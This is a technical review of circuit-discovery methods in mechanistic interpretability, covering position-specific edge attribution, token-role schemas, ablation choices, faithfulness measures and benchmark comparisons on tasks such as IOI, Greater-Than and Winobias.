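IOI is one of the most widely discussed circuits, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of it. The model could then use those descriptions to give the important tokens their own spans. The automatic schema would look as good as the handwritten one, but this would be weak evidence of how the pipeline performs on a new task.

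*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at a later stage, where a language model explains what each component of a known circuit does. Its agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could look at attention patterns, patch components and write its own test prompts. The agent explained circuits from six published analyses, and a second model, GPT-5, judged whether its explanations matched those of the original researchers. The agent did fairly well, but no better than the same model working in a single pass from a fixed set of results.

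The researchers then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without web access. It named all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, all four induction heads and both previous-token heads. It also named the three correct duplicate-token heads, along with two incorrect ones. GPT-5 also reproduced the circuit from memory, but less accurately.

This wasn't obvious from the agent's normal work, because it didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave explanations that didn't perfectly match the published ones. On a task about which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit, but it often guessed a similar procedure from a single example prompt.

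Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results on IOI with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply when more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so the agent wasn't simply repeating what it remembered. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it used memory to make up for the missing information.

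Haklay and colleagues don't report a similar test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the schemas. Some indirect evidence suggests that Claude didn't depend on memory of the published circuits. Its unmasked schema for Greater-Than kept the year whole, although the published circuit has heads that attend specifically to the year's last two digits. One of its IOI schemas combined the two names, which would be strange if Claude was using knowledge of the circuit. But memory may have helped with other schemas, and the absence of terms like "S1" and "IO" proves little, because the later agent rarely used the original terms.

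The 2026 paper also gives a reason not to treat human labels as the final standard. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues instead test whether heads with supposedly the same function are interchangeable, by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they scored groupings of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads in the same group were more alike than heads in different groups. The experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random ones averaged −0.28. The scores varied a lot between runs, as did the validity of the schemas.

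### Other ways to handle token roles

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tests more detailed labels. The researchers assign each token one or more pairs of a role and the filler that occupies it. They then train a separate model for each layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to approximate the token's internal representation from these pairs. The tasks include arithmetic, turning sentences into the passive and following computer code. These labels have to account for what the model represents at each token, whereas a schema only needs to place the token in a span. A similar test could show whether two tokens in one span have the same role for the model, though it would take much more work than calculating a mask.

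*Circuit-Diff* (2026) avoids labelling altogether. It studies how a model represents a fact by using several phrasings of it, in which the same word can be at different positions. Within each prompt, it adds up the scores of a learned feature over all positions. It then combines the totals from m prompts with a power mean:

combined score = ( (1/m) × sum over prompts of total^ρ )^(1/ρ)

With ρ = ½, the result favours features that matter in many phrasings, and with ρ = 2 it favours those that matter strongly in a few. For example, a feature that scores 1 in each of four phrasings gets a combined score of 1 for either ρ. A feature that scores 4 in one phrasing and 0 in the others gets 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. Combining scores this way works for phrasings that no single schema could cover, but it loses information about position. With a schema, the power mean could still help show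 whether an edge between two spans matters in most prompts or only in a few.

### Checklist for accepting a schema

1. Run the pipeline at least three times, and choose a run before looking at the faithfulness of its circuit.
2. Check validity for each template or sentence type, as well as for the whole dataset. Reject a schema that removes most prompts of one type.
3. Label at least one prompt of each type by hand and compare. Count how many prompts match completely, since the average over spans can hide frequent small errors.
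4. Look at some of the prompts with empty spans, and at some where a usually empty span has been filled.
5. Make sure that the last token and the tokens that the mask often marks have their own spans. In longer spans, check whether the edge scores of individual tokens cancel out.
6. For a published task, ask the language model what it knows about the circuit, and try the pipeline on an unpublished task too.

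## Selecting the edges and testing the circuit

Keeping the highest-scoring edges is the simplest way to turn scores into a circuit, but the result often has no connected path from the token embeddings to the output. Haklay and colleagues therefore avoid this method.

Routes break when an effect passes through one edge and then spreads over many. Suppose an MLP gets its important input through an edge that scores 0.9, and affects the answer through nine outgoing edges that score 0.1 each. A cutoff of 0.2 keeps the edge into the MLP but none of the edges out of it, so the MLP can't affect the answer. The reverse can happen when a component has one strong outgoing edge but only weak incoming ones. Separating positions makes such breaks more likely, since a single value can affect the answer through a head's output at several later positions.

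### Building the circuit backwards from the output

Haklay and colleagues instead adapt a greedy algorithm by Hanna and colleagues:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output at the last token position.
2. Look at all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, and add the one with the highest absolute score. If its sender isn't in the circuit yet, add the sender too.
3. Repeat step 2 until the circuit has N edges.
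4. Remove every node that no path connects to a token embedding, along with its edges.

The sender of an edge can be at an earlier token position than the receiver, so the search moves back through the prompt as well as through the layers. Here is a made-up example for the Greater-Than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where "41" is at position 8 and the last token at position 12:

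| Edge | From | To | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | head H at 12 | output at 12 | 0.50 |
| B | head H at 8 | head H at 12 (value edge) | 0.40 |
| C | embedding of "41" at 8 | value input of head H at 8 | 0.30 |
| D | MLP 2 at 8 | MLP 4 at 8 | 0.90 |
| E | MLP 10 at 12 | output at 12 | 0.35 |

With N = 4, the search starts at the output. Only A and E lead into it, and A has the higher score, so the search adds A and head H at position 12. This makes B available, which scores higher than E. Adding B takes the search from position 12 to position 8. The search then adds E (0.35) and C (0.30), which reaches the embedding of "41". The algorithm then removes MLP 10 and edge E, because nothing in the circuit leads into that MLP. The finished circuit has three edges, C, B and A, which form a route from "41" to the output.

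Keeping the four highest scores would have given D, A, B and E. That set has no route from any token to the output.

The greedy search has its own weakness, because it considers only the next edge. Edge D has the highest score, but the search can reach it only through an edge out of MLP 4. If the best of those edges scores 0.05, the search has to add it before D, and a small circuit will contain neither.

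As Haklay and colleagues describe it, the algorithm also checks only whether nodes are connected and doesn't distinguish between a head's inputs. If edge C led into the query input of head H at position 8 instead of the value input, the algorithm would still treat the circuit as connected. But the query at position 8 affects only the head's output at position 8, so nothing would pass from C to B. Before interpreting a route, it is therefore worth checking that each value edge follows an edge into a value input, and that each key edge follows an edge into a key input.

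### Running the model with only the circuit

To test a circuit, the researcher runs the model on each clean prompt and ablates every token-level edge outside the circuit. Each component's input is a sum over its incoming edges. An edge in the circuit contributes its sender's output from this run, while any other edge contributes a replacement, such as the sender's output at the same position in the counterfactual run.

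Haklay and colleagues extended this procedure to edges between positions. The natural way to do this is to make the same replacements as in PEAP's scoring formulas. When a head at position t combines values from earlier positions t′, it uses the current value from each t′ whose value edge is in the circuit, and the counterfactual value from the others.

In the three-edge example, the counterfactual prompt has 1701 in place of 1741. Head H's value input at position 8 receives the embedding of "41", and everything else in that input comes from the 1701 prompt. The value edge carries the result to position 12, where the head combines it with counterfactual values from all other positions. The head's output is then added to the counterfactual outputs of every other component to produce the final logits. If the model still assigns more probability to years above 41, the information about "41"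 must have reached the logits through these three edges.

This also explains why removing MLP 10 was harmless. With all its inputs ablated, the MLP would have produced the same output as in the counterfactual run, so keeping its outgoing edge would have changed nothing. If the replacements are averages, removing the MLP can make a small difference, because its output for an average input isn't the average of its outputs.

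### Soft and hard faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues compare the ablated model with the full model in two ways:

soft faithfulness = M(circuit) / M(full model)

hard faithfulness = 1 if both give the same top token at the last position, otherwise 0

M is the output measure, such as the logit difference in IOI. Averaging hard faithfulness over prompts gives the share on which the circuit and the full model agree. The two measures can disagree completely, as these invented logits show:

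| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16 | 12 | 13 | 4.0 | | |
| Circuit 1 | 11 | 7.4 | 12 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Circuit 2 | 14 | 13.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 1 |

Circuit 1 separates the two names almost as well as the full model but no longer makes a name the most likely next word. Circuit 2 gives the right word by a small margin. Soft faithfulness is more common, but Haklay and colleagues consider hard faithfulness closer to what the model does.

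Each measure can also hide part of a circuit's behaviour. The Winobias experiments use prompts that the full model answers with a gender stereotype, but some small circuits favour the correct person instead. Hard faithfulness counts this as a mismatch like any other, whereas soft faithfulness becomes negative.

An empty circuit doesn't always have a soft faithfulness of zero. Suppose the full model scores 0.8 on Greater-Than, and the model with everything ablated still scores 0.2, because many of the years it considers likely after 1701 happen to be above 41. The empty circuit then has a soft faithfulness of 0.25. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, correct for this by subtracting the counterfactual score first:

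(M(circuit) − M(counterfactual)) / (M(full model) − M(counterfactual))

A circuit that scores 0.5 would have a soft faithfulness of 0.63, but only 0.5 by this formula.

### Six choices in every ablation

Both measures depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues identify six choices:

1. **Granularity:** the units of the graph, for example whole heads, their separate query, key and value inputs, single neurons or learned features.
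2. **Component:** whether to ablate nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.
3. **Value:** a counterfactual value (also called resampling), an average, zeros or random noise.
4. **Token positions:** whether the test treats all positions alike or distinguishes the ones named in the circuit.
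5. **Direction:** whether to put counterfactual values into a clean run or clean values into a counterfactual run.
6. **Set:** whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it.

The last two choices determine how strict the test is. When a researcher puts counterfactual values everywhere outside the circuit, clean information can reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit's clean values in a counterfactual run also tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. But the restored information can travel through edges outside the circuit, so a circuit with missing edges may still pass.

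Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices. These are three of them:

| Subject of the study | Component | Value | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | nodes | clean | all |
| Factual recall | nodes | clean | specific |
| IOI | nodes (paths in the search) | average | specific |
| ACDC | edges | counterfactual | all |
| Python documentation | nodes | clean | all (specific in the search) |
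| Greater-Than | paths | counterfactual | all |
| Sports of famous athletes | paths | counterfactual | specific |

### How the IOI circuit's 87% changes

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by replacing the outputs of nodes at specific positions with averages. Miller and colleagues changed these choices and measured the circuit again.

Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. At specific positions, the median was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. The edges outside the circuit must therefore, on balance, push the model away from the right answer. This is a problem for the original result, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions, and this test matches that claim best. Ablating nodes leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including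 those outside the circuit. Such extra edges can also make a circuit look more accurate than it is, by up to 85 percentage points in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

Counterfactual values gave lower scores than average values, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges. In other comparisons, the replacement value changes which circuit scores best. Seth and colleagues tested circuits of the same size from six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small. When they patched the edges outside the circuit with counterfactual values, EAP-GP, a variant of EAP, scored 1.00 and CD-T scored 0.89. When they set the components outside the circuit to zero, EAP-GP scored 0.22 and CD-T scored 1.00.

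Miller and colleagues write that ablating "at every token position" consistently lowered the scores. They put ACDC in the same category, and ACDC's pooled circuits keep their edges at every position, so the all-position test seems to keep the IOI circuit's heads active throughout the prompt. The specific-position test also ablates those heads wherever the circuit doesn't use them. On this reading, the all-position test gave the lower score even though it keeps more of the model, which is easy to miss because its description sounds harsher. For the edge-level circuit, a lower score could even be closer to the full model's 100%.

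The result was different for the Python documentation circuit, whose discoverers had specified token positions but ignored them when testing. When Miller and colleagues took the positions into account, the scores dropped sharply for both nodes and edges. They conclude that the circuit's components contribute a lot at positions the original description leaves out, an omission that a test pooled across positions can't detect.

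Scores on IOI were higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts. They also varied widely between individual prompts. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. The score also depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher percentages when they divided first, and they recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

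### An edge that carries only position

There is no ground truth for which edges of a trained model belong in a circuit, so Miller and colleagues also used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One of their compiled models reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

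The model uses only one MLP in the first layer and one attention head in the second. An edge also runs directly from the input to the head. This edge carries information about the letters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

This edge is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation. Zero ablation replaces the edge's value with zeros, which destroys the information that the token is in the third position, and the model fails. Counterfactual ablation replaces the value with one from another prompt. That value carries the same position information, so the output doesn't change.

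Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their answer key for this model, but the three search algorithms they tested used or approximated counterfactual ablation, so the algorithms seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the key and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

PEAP circuits built with counterfactual prompts also miss edges that carry only position information. Both prompts have the same length, so GPT-2 adds the same position vector to the fourth token in each. An edge that only supplied the position information a previous-token head uses to find its target would score zero and be left out of the circuit, even if the head couldn't work without it. Detecting such an edge requires replacing activations with zeros or using a counterfactual prompt that moves a word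 to another position.

### Averages over aligned positions

Averaging over prompts preserves what they have in common at a position only if that position has the same role in each. Position 8 is "41" in the war prompt but the first "17" in the version with "Black Plague". Suppose a component outputs 4 at the last two digits of a year and 0 at the first two. Averaging over equal numbers of both prompts gives 2, which the component never outputs at either position. Ablating with that value removes more than the information about which year it is, and gives later layers an input they have never received. A low score could then be due to damage from the ablation rather than a gap in the circuit.

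A schema allows averaging by span, which fixes most of this problem. But "41" is at position 8 in one prompt and 9 in the other, so the average also mixes two position vectors and blurs the positional information that ablation with averages is supposed to preserve. It is safest to average separately within each group of prompts with the same template and length. Wang and colleagues computed averages at each token position from about seven prompts per template.

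Small groups of prompts create another problem. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score kept rising as they averaged over more prompts, so two research teams can get different results from the same circuit just because their sample sizes differ. Haklay and colleagues used 16 prompts of four kinds for their Winobias averages.

Replacing a component's output with an average can do a lot of damage even when the average is taken at the matching position. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tests the model's MLPs at the subject of the sentence by replacing their outputs with the average at that position. Ablation was unusually destructive in the first layer, so the published circuit starts at the second.

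### Counting the edges fairly

Researchers usually compare circuits by their faithfulness at a given size. But an edge in a pooled circuit is active at every position, so on a prompt with T tokens they can count it as one edge or as T edges.

For example, take a pooled circuit with 1,000 edges and 50 attention heads on a 14-token prompt. Counting each edge at every position gives 14,000 edges. The 50 heads also keep all their connections between positions, which in PEAP's graph add 315 edges per head, or 15,750 in total, bringing the pooled circuit to 29,750 edges. A position-specific circuit with 5,000 edges is five times as large as the pooled circuit if each pooled edge is counted once, but about a sixth of its size if all 29,750 are counted.

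How to count edges depends on what is being compared. To compare how much of the model stays active, the researcher should count every copy of an edge, including the connections between positions. To compare how long it takes to write the circuit down, the researcher should count a pooled edge once. A pooled edge even takes slightly less information to specify, because picking one of 32,491 pooled edges takes 15 bits, while picking one of the 500,234 edges in the 14-token graph takes 19.

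Haklay and colleagues count token-level edges for position-specific circuits, but they don't state how they count edges for the pooled circuits in their curves. The sizes they give for the full graphs include every position, so the edge counts in the curves probably do too.

The counting method can make a large difference. On Greater-Than, the paper reports that position-specific circuits need "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" than pooled circuits for similar faithfulness. If that comparison counts each pooled edge at all 12 positions, counting it once would shrink a hundredfold gap to about eightfold. If it already counts each pooled edge once, the gap in active edges is even larger than reported.

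The number of edges counted can also depend on the software. Miller and colleagues note that the original ACDC code includes two kinds of edge that their own library leaves out, although the underlying graphs are equivalent. They compared the two by the proportion of edges in the circuit rather than the number.

### Software for ablation at chosen positions

Haklay and colleagues have released the code for PEAP, which is the obvious choice for testing a complete position-specific circuit.

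AutoCircuit, the library by Miller and colleagues, can also ablate edges at chosen token positions, and supports counterfactual values, averages and zeros. It is much faster than the original ACDC code. *How To Do Patching Fast* explains that it gives each edge a mask, a number m that blends the clean and counterfactual values:

value passed on = clean + m × (counterfactual − clean)

The edge is clean at m = 0 and fully ablated at m = 1. The gradient of the output measure with respect to m at m = 0 equals the EAP score. A researcher can therefore use the same masks to score the edges and test the circuit, and can also train the masks to find a circuit directly. However, Miller and colleagues describe separate positions only for edges between components, not for the links inside a head that carry information between positions.

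CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, includes PEAP as one of 13 search methods. They place PEAP in their research tier, meaning they have validated it only on IOI in GPT-2. The toolkit can ablate with zeros, ordinary averages or "mean-positional" averages, which are presumably taken separately at each position. But its standard file format stores one score for each component or neuron, and Seth and colleagues describe no way to ablate a component at some positions and keep it at others. Anyone who runs PEAP through CircuitKIT will therefore probably still need PEAP's own code to test the result as a position-specific circuit.

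## How position-specific and pooled circuits compare

Haklay and colleagues compared position-specific and pooled circuits on three tasks, using 500 prompts per task to find the circuits and another 500 to test them. The pooled circuits used EAP scores. The position-specific circuits used PEAP with schemas written by people, by Claude, or by Claude with the saliency mask, which marks the tokens that most affect the answer.

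In every task, the position-specific circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than the pooled ones. The paper plots faithfulness against circuit size and describes the differences mostly in words, so readers can only roughly estimate the size of the gain.

| Task | Model | Correct answers | Ablation values | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 100% | same prompt with a first year ending in 01 | probability of valid years minus invalid ones |
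| IOI, ABBA | GPT-2 small | 92.5% | prompt with three other names | logit difference between the two names |
| IOI, BABA | GPT-2 small | 87.1% | same | same |
| IOI, ABBA | Llama-3-8B | 71.7% | same | same |
| IOI, BABA | Llama-3-8B | 73.4% | same | same |
| Winobias, first person correct | Llama-3-8B | 34.5% | averages over 16 prompts | logit difference between the two professions |
| Winobias, second person correct | Llama-3-8B | 29.2% | same | same |

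For Greater-Than and IOI, the researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. For Winobias, they kept only those where it gave the stereotyped answer.

### Greater-Than

A model scores 0.8 on this task if it gives a probability of 0.85 to endings above 41 and 0.05 to the others. The gap between position-specific and pooled circuits was large, and the pattern was similar across all three runs of the schema pipeline.

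The masked schema did about as well as the human one. Circuits from the unmasked schema, which kept the starting year in one span, were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at large ones. Greater-Than is an easy test of schemas because each word can have its own span.

Judging by the scale of the plots, soft faithfulness starts as low as about −0.5. A likely reason is that a nearly empty circuit answers the counterfactual prompt instead of the original. For a war that began in 1701, as in the counterfactual prompt, the model may well predict an end year soon afterwards, and most such years are too early for a war that began in 1741.

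The task doesn't work in Llama-3-8B, which got 0% of the prompts right. Llama splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, but the prompt ends with the two-digit token "17". Haklay and colleagues suggest that Llama's training data never had another two-digit token following one like this. The model predicts whitespace instead. A version for Llama could end the prompt after the year's third digit and have the model predict the fourth, but this would test a different and narrower comparison.

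### Indirect object identification

GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI is lower here than the 99.3% Wang and colleagues found, presumably because the correct name has to be the most likely of all tokens, not just more likely than the other name.

In GPT-2 small, position-specific circuits again did better than pooled ones for both name orders. The masked schema came close to the human one, and the unmasked schema was somewhat behind. However, the differences between schemas were small in three of the six runs (each name order had three), and they were smaller for soft faithfulness than for hard faithfulness. The mask therefore seems to help, but less than keeping positions separate does.

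In Llama-3-8B, every kind of schema beat pooling, but the schemas hardly differed from each other. The paper's main text says that Claude's schemas were slightly better than the human one, and suggests that a schema designed for GPT-2 small may not suit a larger model. The appendix, which covers all the runs, finds no significant difference. The appendix is the safer guide, so there is little difference to explain.

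Label quality also seems to have mattered little in Llama. Claude labelled the BABA prompts less accurately without the mask than with it, yet the circuits were about equally faithful. The errors may have been consistent enough to do little harm, or the most important edges may involve the names and the last token, which are easy to label.

### Winobias

A typical Winobias prompt is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a sentence asking who the pronoun refers to. The right answer is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B chose the nurse in 64.8% of such prompts and the doctor in 34.5%. In prompts where the stereotype agreed with the right answer, such as when the nurse offered the apples, the model was correct 81.6% of the time.

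Any single counterfactual would isolate only part of what the model does here. Changing "she" to "he", for example, would mainly reveal the components that respond to gender. Haklay and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, averaging over a mix of prompts with "she" and prompts with "he". The correct answer fits the gender stereotype in half of these prompts and goes against it in the other half.

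The position-specific circuits were again more faithful at small sizes, but the soft faithfulness curves first drop well below zero, then rise towards one as the circuits grow. The output measure is the logit of the correct profession minus that of the stereotyped one. It is negative for the full model, which gives the stereotyped profession the higher logit. If the full model scores −2 and a circuit scores +1, soft faithfulness is −0.5. In one run it reaches about −3, which means that the circuit's logit difference was about three times as large as the full model's, but in favour of the correct profession. Near the low point, the circuits often ranked the correct profession first.

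Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both the correct and the stereotyped answer, and that the balance between them changes as the circuit grows. The selection method may also contribute, because it ranks edges by absolute score without balancing those that favour each answer. If many of the strongest edges favour the correct answer, a small circuit will give that answer until it includes enough weaker edges that favour the stereotyped one. The larger drop with separate positions fits this explanation, because a position-specific circuit can include a strong edge without the copies at other positions that might partly counteract it.

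The unusual shape also makes it hard to say which schema is best. The main text describes the masked schema as comparable to the human one, but in the appendix the human schema generally gives the best match with the model's top answer. Its curve looks like the others shifted towards smaller circuits.

### Finer choices or a better ranking

The curves combine two possible advantages of position-specific circuits. A position-specific circuit can drop an edge at the positions where it does nothing, which makes the circuit smaller even if it uses the same edges as the pooled one. It may also use better edges, because scores from different positions don't cancel or add up misleadingly.

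Dropping useless copies could by itself explain a large gap in circuit size. For example, a pooled circuit with 200 edges and 30 attention heads has 2,400 within-position edges on the 12-token Greater-Than prompt if every copy is counted. Each head also has 234 edges inside it, which adds 7,020. If each of the 200 edges matters at only one position, and each head needs only one key, one query and one value edge, the same mechanism takes 290 edges instead of 9,420, a 32-fold reduction with no change in the ranking.

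Some of this saving comes from the task itself. The counterfactual leaves the first seven tokens unchanged, so seven of the 12 copies of each within-position edge in a pooled circuit have no effect on the result.

Two additional tests could separate the advantages:

- Take the pooled circuit and remove the copies with the lowest scores at their own positions. How far it shrinks before faithfulness falls would show the gain from finer choices.
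- Take the position-specific circuit and restore each of its edges at every position. If it is more faithful than a pooled circuit with the same number of distinct connections, the ranking is better too.

Haklay and colleagues report neither test. They found that pooling changes about 17% of the top-ranked edges on IOI. This makes it plausible that separating positions gives a better ranking, but circuits with quite different edges can work equally well. With CD-T, which selects heads rather than edges, separating positions helped on IOI but not on Greater-Than, so the gain may depend on the method as well as the task.

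### Stronger pooled methods

The pooled baseline used ordinary EAP. PEAP uses the same kind of gradient, so comparing them is a fair test of separating positions. But there are better pooled methods, such as EAP-IG, which averages gradients.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares many such methods on the same models and tasks. Besides IOI, the tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The benchmark measures faithfulness f on a scale where the fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. It tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and summarises the curve in two numbers:

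CPR = area under f, as the share of edges k goes from 0 to 1

CMD = area between f and 1, over the same range

If f were 1.1 at every size, CPR would be 1.1 and CMD would be 0.1. A circuit that outperforms the full model therefore scores better on CPR but worse on CMD than one that matches it.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table shows CMD (lower is better) and then CPR (higher is better) for IOI.

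| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.01 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.01 / 2.08 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | – | – |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.04 / 3.01 | 0.01 / 2.39 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | – | – |

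CMD and CPR are measured on different circuits, because the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score for CMD and by signed score for CPR. By CMD, plain EAP is as good as EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and in Llama-3.1, which is closely related to the Llama model that Haklay and colleagues studied. Their baseline may therefore be stronger on IOI than it seems. By CPR, EAP-IG is much better in all four models.

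More accurate scores don't always produce better circuits. Patching each edge individually measures its effect exactly, but in Qwen this method did much worse than EAP-IG. That may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for this slow method. They also point out that it tests edges one at a time, while evaluating a circuit involves ablating many edges together. PEAP's scores have the same limitation, so separating them by position can't guarantee a more faithful circuit.

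Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about edge selection in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how edges are chosen for the circuit. When they recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data, 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Their changes include filtering out such edges, reserving a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replacing the greedy search with an optimisation method that maximises the total score.

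The optimisation method found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores may be the weak point. Reserving places for positive edges nearly halved CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small on the validation data, from 0.041 to 0.022, but made it slightly worse in some other cases. The same approach would be worth trying on Winobias, with the sign reversed to favour edges that support the stereotyped answer. The optimisation method is less practical for PEAP because it already scales poorly with the number of edges, and a graph with separate positions has many more edges.

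### Why the benchmark doesn't settle the question

Neither MIB nor its shared task scores position-specific circuits. A submitted circuit is a list of components and edges, each with a score or a yes-or-no decision, with no entry for token position. Researchers could submit a PEAP circuit only after merging its positions, which would remove the position information they wanted to test. All five PEAP authors also worked on MIB, but PEAP isn't among its baselines. The other half of the benchmark, which tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept, does let researchers choose token positions for each prompt.

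MIB's rule for circuit size could be extended to positions. If a circuit includes only a tenth of a component's neurons, the benchmark counts each of the component's edges in the circuit as a tenth of an edge. An edge active at one of 12 positions could similarly count as a twelfth. Edges between positions would need a separate rule.

Even then, CMD might not show much of the benefit. It weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of its range. Haklay and colleagues plot size on a logarithmic scale, which makes differences between small circuits easy to see. EAP's CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small is already 0.03, so no method could lower it by more than that. The size of the smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness, such as 0.9, would show the benefit better.

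As of late 2026, no independent study seems to have directly compared PEAP with pooling. Seth and colleagues include PEAP in their toolkit but omit it from their comparison of six algorithms on IOI. Feldhus and colleagues use PEAP to study how models grade text, but they don't test it against pooling. They chose it because a model that grades text has to relate separate parts of the prompt, such as a premise and a hypothesis.

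The existing results also come entirely from templated prompts, with one template for Greater-Than, 15 for IOI and 33 pairs for Winobias. The circuits are tested on the same templates used to find them, so the results don't show how well a circuit would handle new wordings. Less regular text would be harder for PEAP, which needs a schema that fits every prompt and a source of ablation values. *Beyond Patching* notes that matching counterfactual prompts are much harder to construct for natural text or tasks with several steps. Using averages as the ablation values, as in Winobias, avoids the need for matching pairs, but it also works best when the prompts share a structure.

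## Two position-specific circuits read in detail

A faithfulness score doesn't measure what information moves along each edge. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) worked this out for prompts that teach a language model a task by example. Feldhus and colleagues tried to do the same for models that grade text, though one of their main tests is weaker than it looks.

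### Learning a task from examples

A few-shot prompt gives the model solved examples and then a new input. It might pair "Moldova" with "Chisinau", "Georgia" with "Tbilisi" and "Tanzania" with "Dodoma", and end with "Germany". The model should answer "Berlin", although the prompt contains no instructions.

Bakalova and colleagues used five tasks of this kind, mostly with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, an open model from Google. They divided each prompt into slots, with four for each example: the input, a tab, the output and a line break. The new input and the tab after it fill the last two slots, so a prompt with three examples has 14. Like a span in a dataset schema, a slot can contain several tokens, which is necessary for names like "Kuala Lumpur".

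In their first graph, the only nodes are these slots. An edge from one slot to another represents all the information that attention moves between them, across all heads and layers. A prompt with three examples has only 91 possible edges between different slots, few enough to reason about by hand.

To ablate an edge from slot A to slot B, the researchers make a corrupted prompt by replacing all inputs and outputs with random words, keeping the separators and the number of tokens the same. Tokens in B then attend to A using A's keys and values from the corrupted prompt. B keeps its own queries, and all other slots still receive A's normal keys and values. This amounts to ablating PEAP's key and value edges together in all heads, but the researchers measure the effect directly instead of estimating it from gradients. They don't intervene on the MLPs, so the circuit describes which slots exchange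 information but not what happens inside a slot.

### Adding edges until the circuit works

Earlier research suggested a simple circuit for few-shot prompts, in which each output slot collects information from its own input, and the last tab collects information from all the outputs and the new input. Bakalova and colleagues call this the parallel circuit because it processes every example independently. They ablated all other edges between slots and counted how often the model still wrote exactly the right answer. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt.

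| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Final circuit | Edges added to the parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | 96% | none |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% | each input to the next input, each output to the next output |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | same |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% | same |
| Capitalise a word | 99% | 55% | 97% | each output to all later outputs |

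The parallel circuit reaches at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation, so something else must contribute to the model's accuracy on those two.

To find it, the researchers first ablated all edges to and from every separator except the last tab in the full model, which lowered accuracy by at most eight points. They then added other groups of edges to the parallel circuit, one group at a time. For the capitalisation task, only edges between outputs helped, raising accuracy from 55% to 97%. For the capitals task, edges between inputs raised it from 41% to 81%, but edges from outputs to later inputs worked just as well (82%). Bakalova and colleagues chose the edges between inputs because they create fewer routes to interpret. The final circuit is therefore one set of edges that is enough for the task, and the model may also use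 edges outside it.

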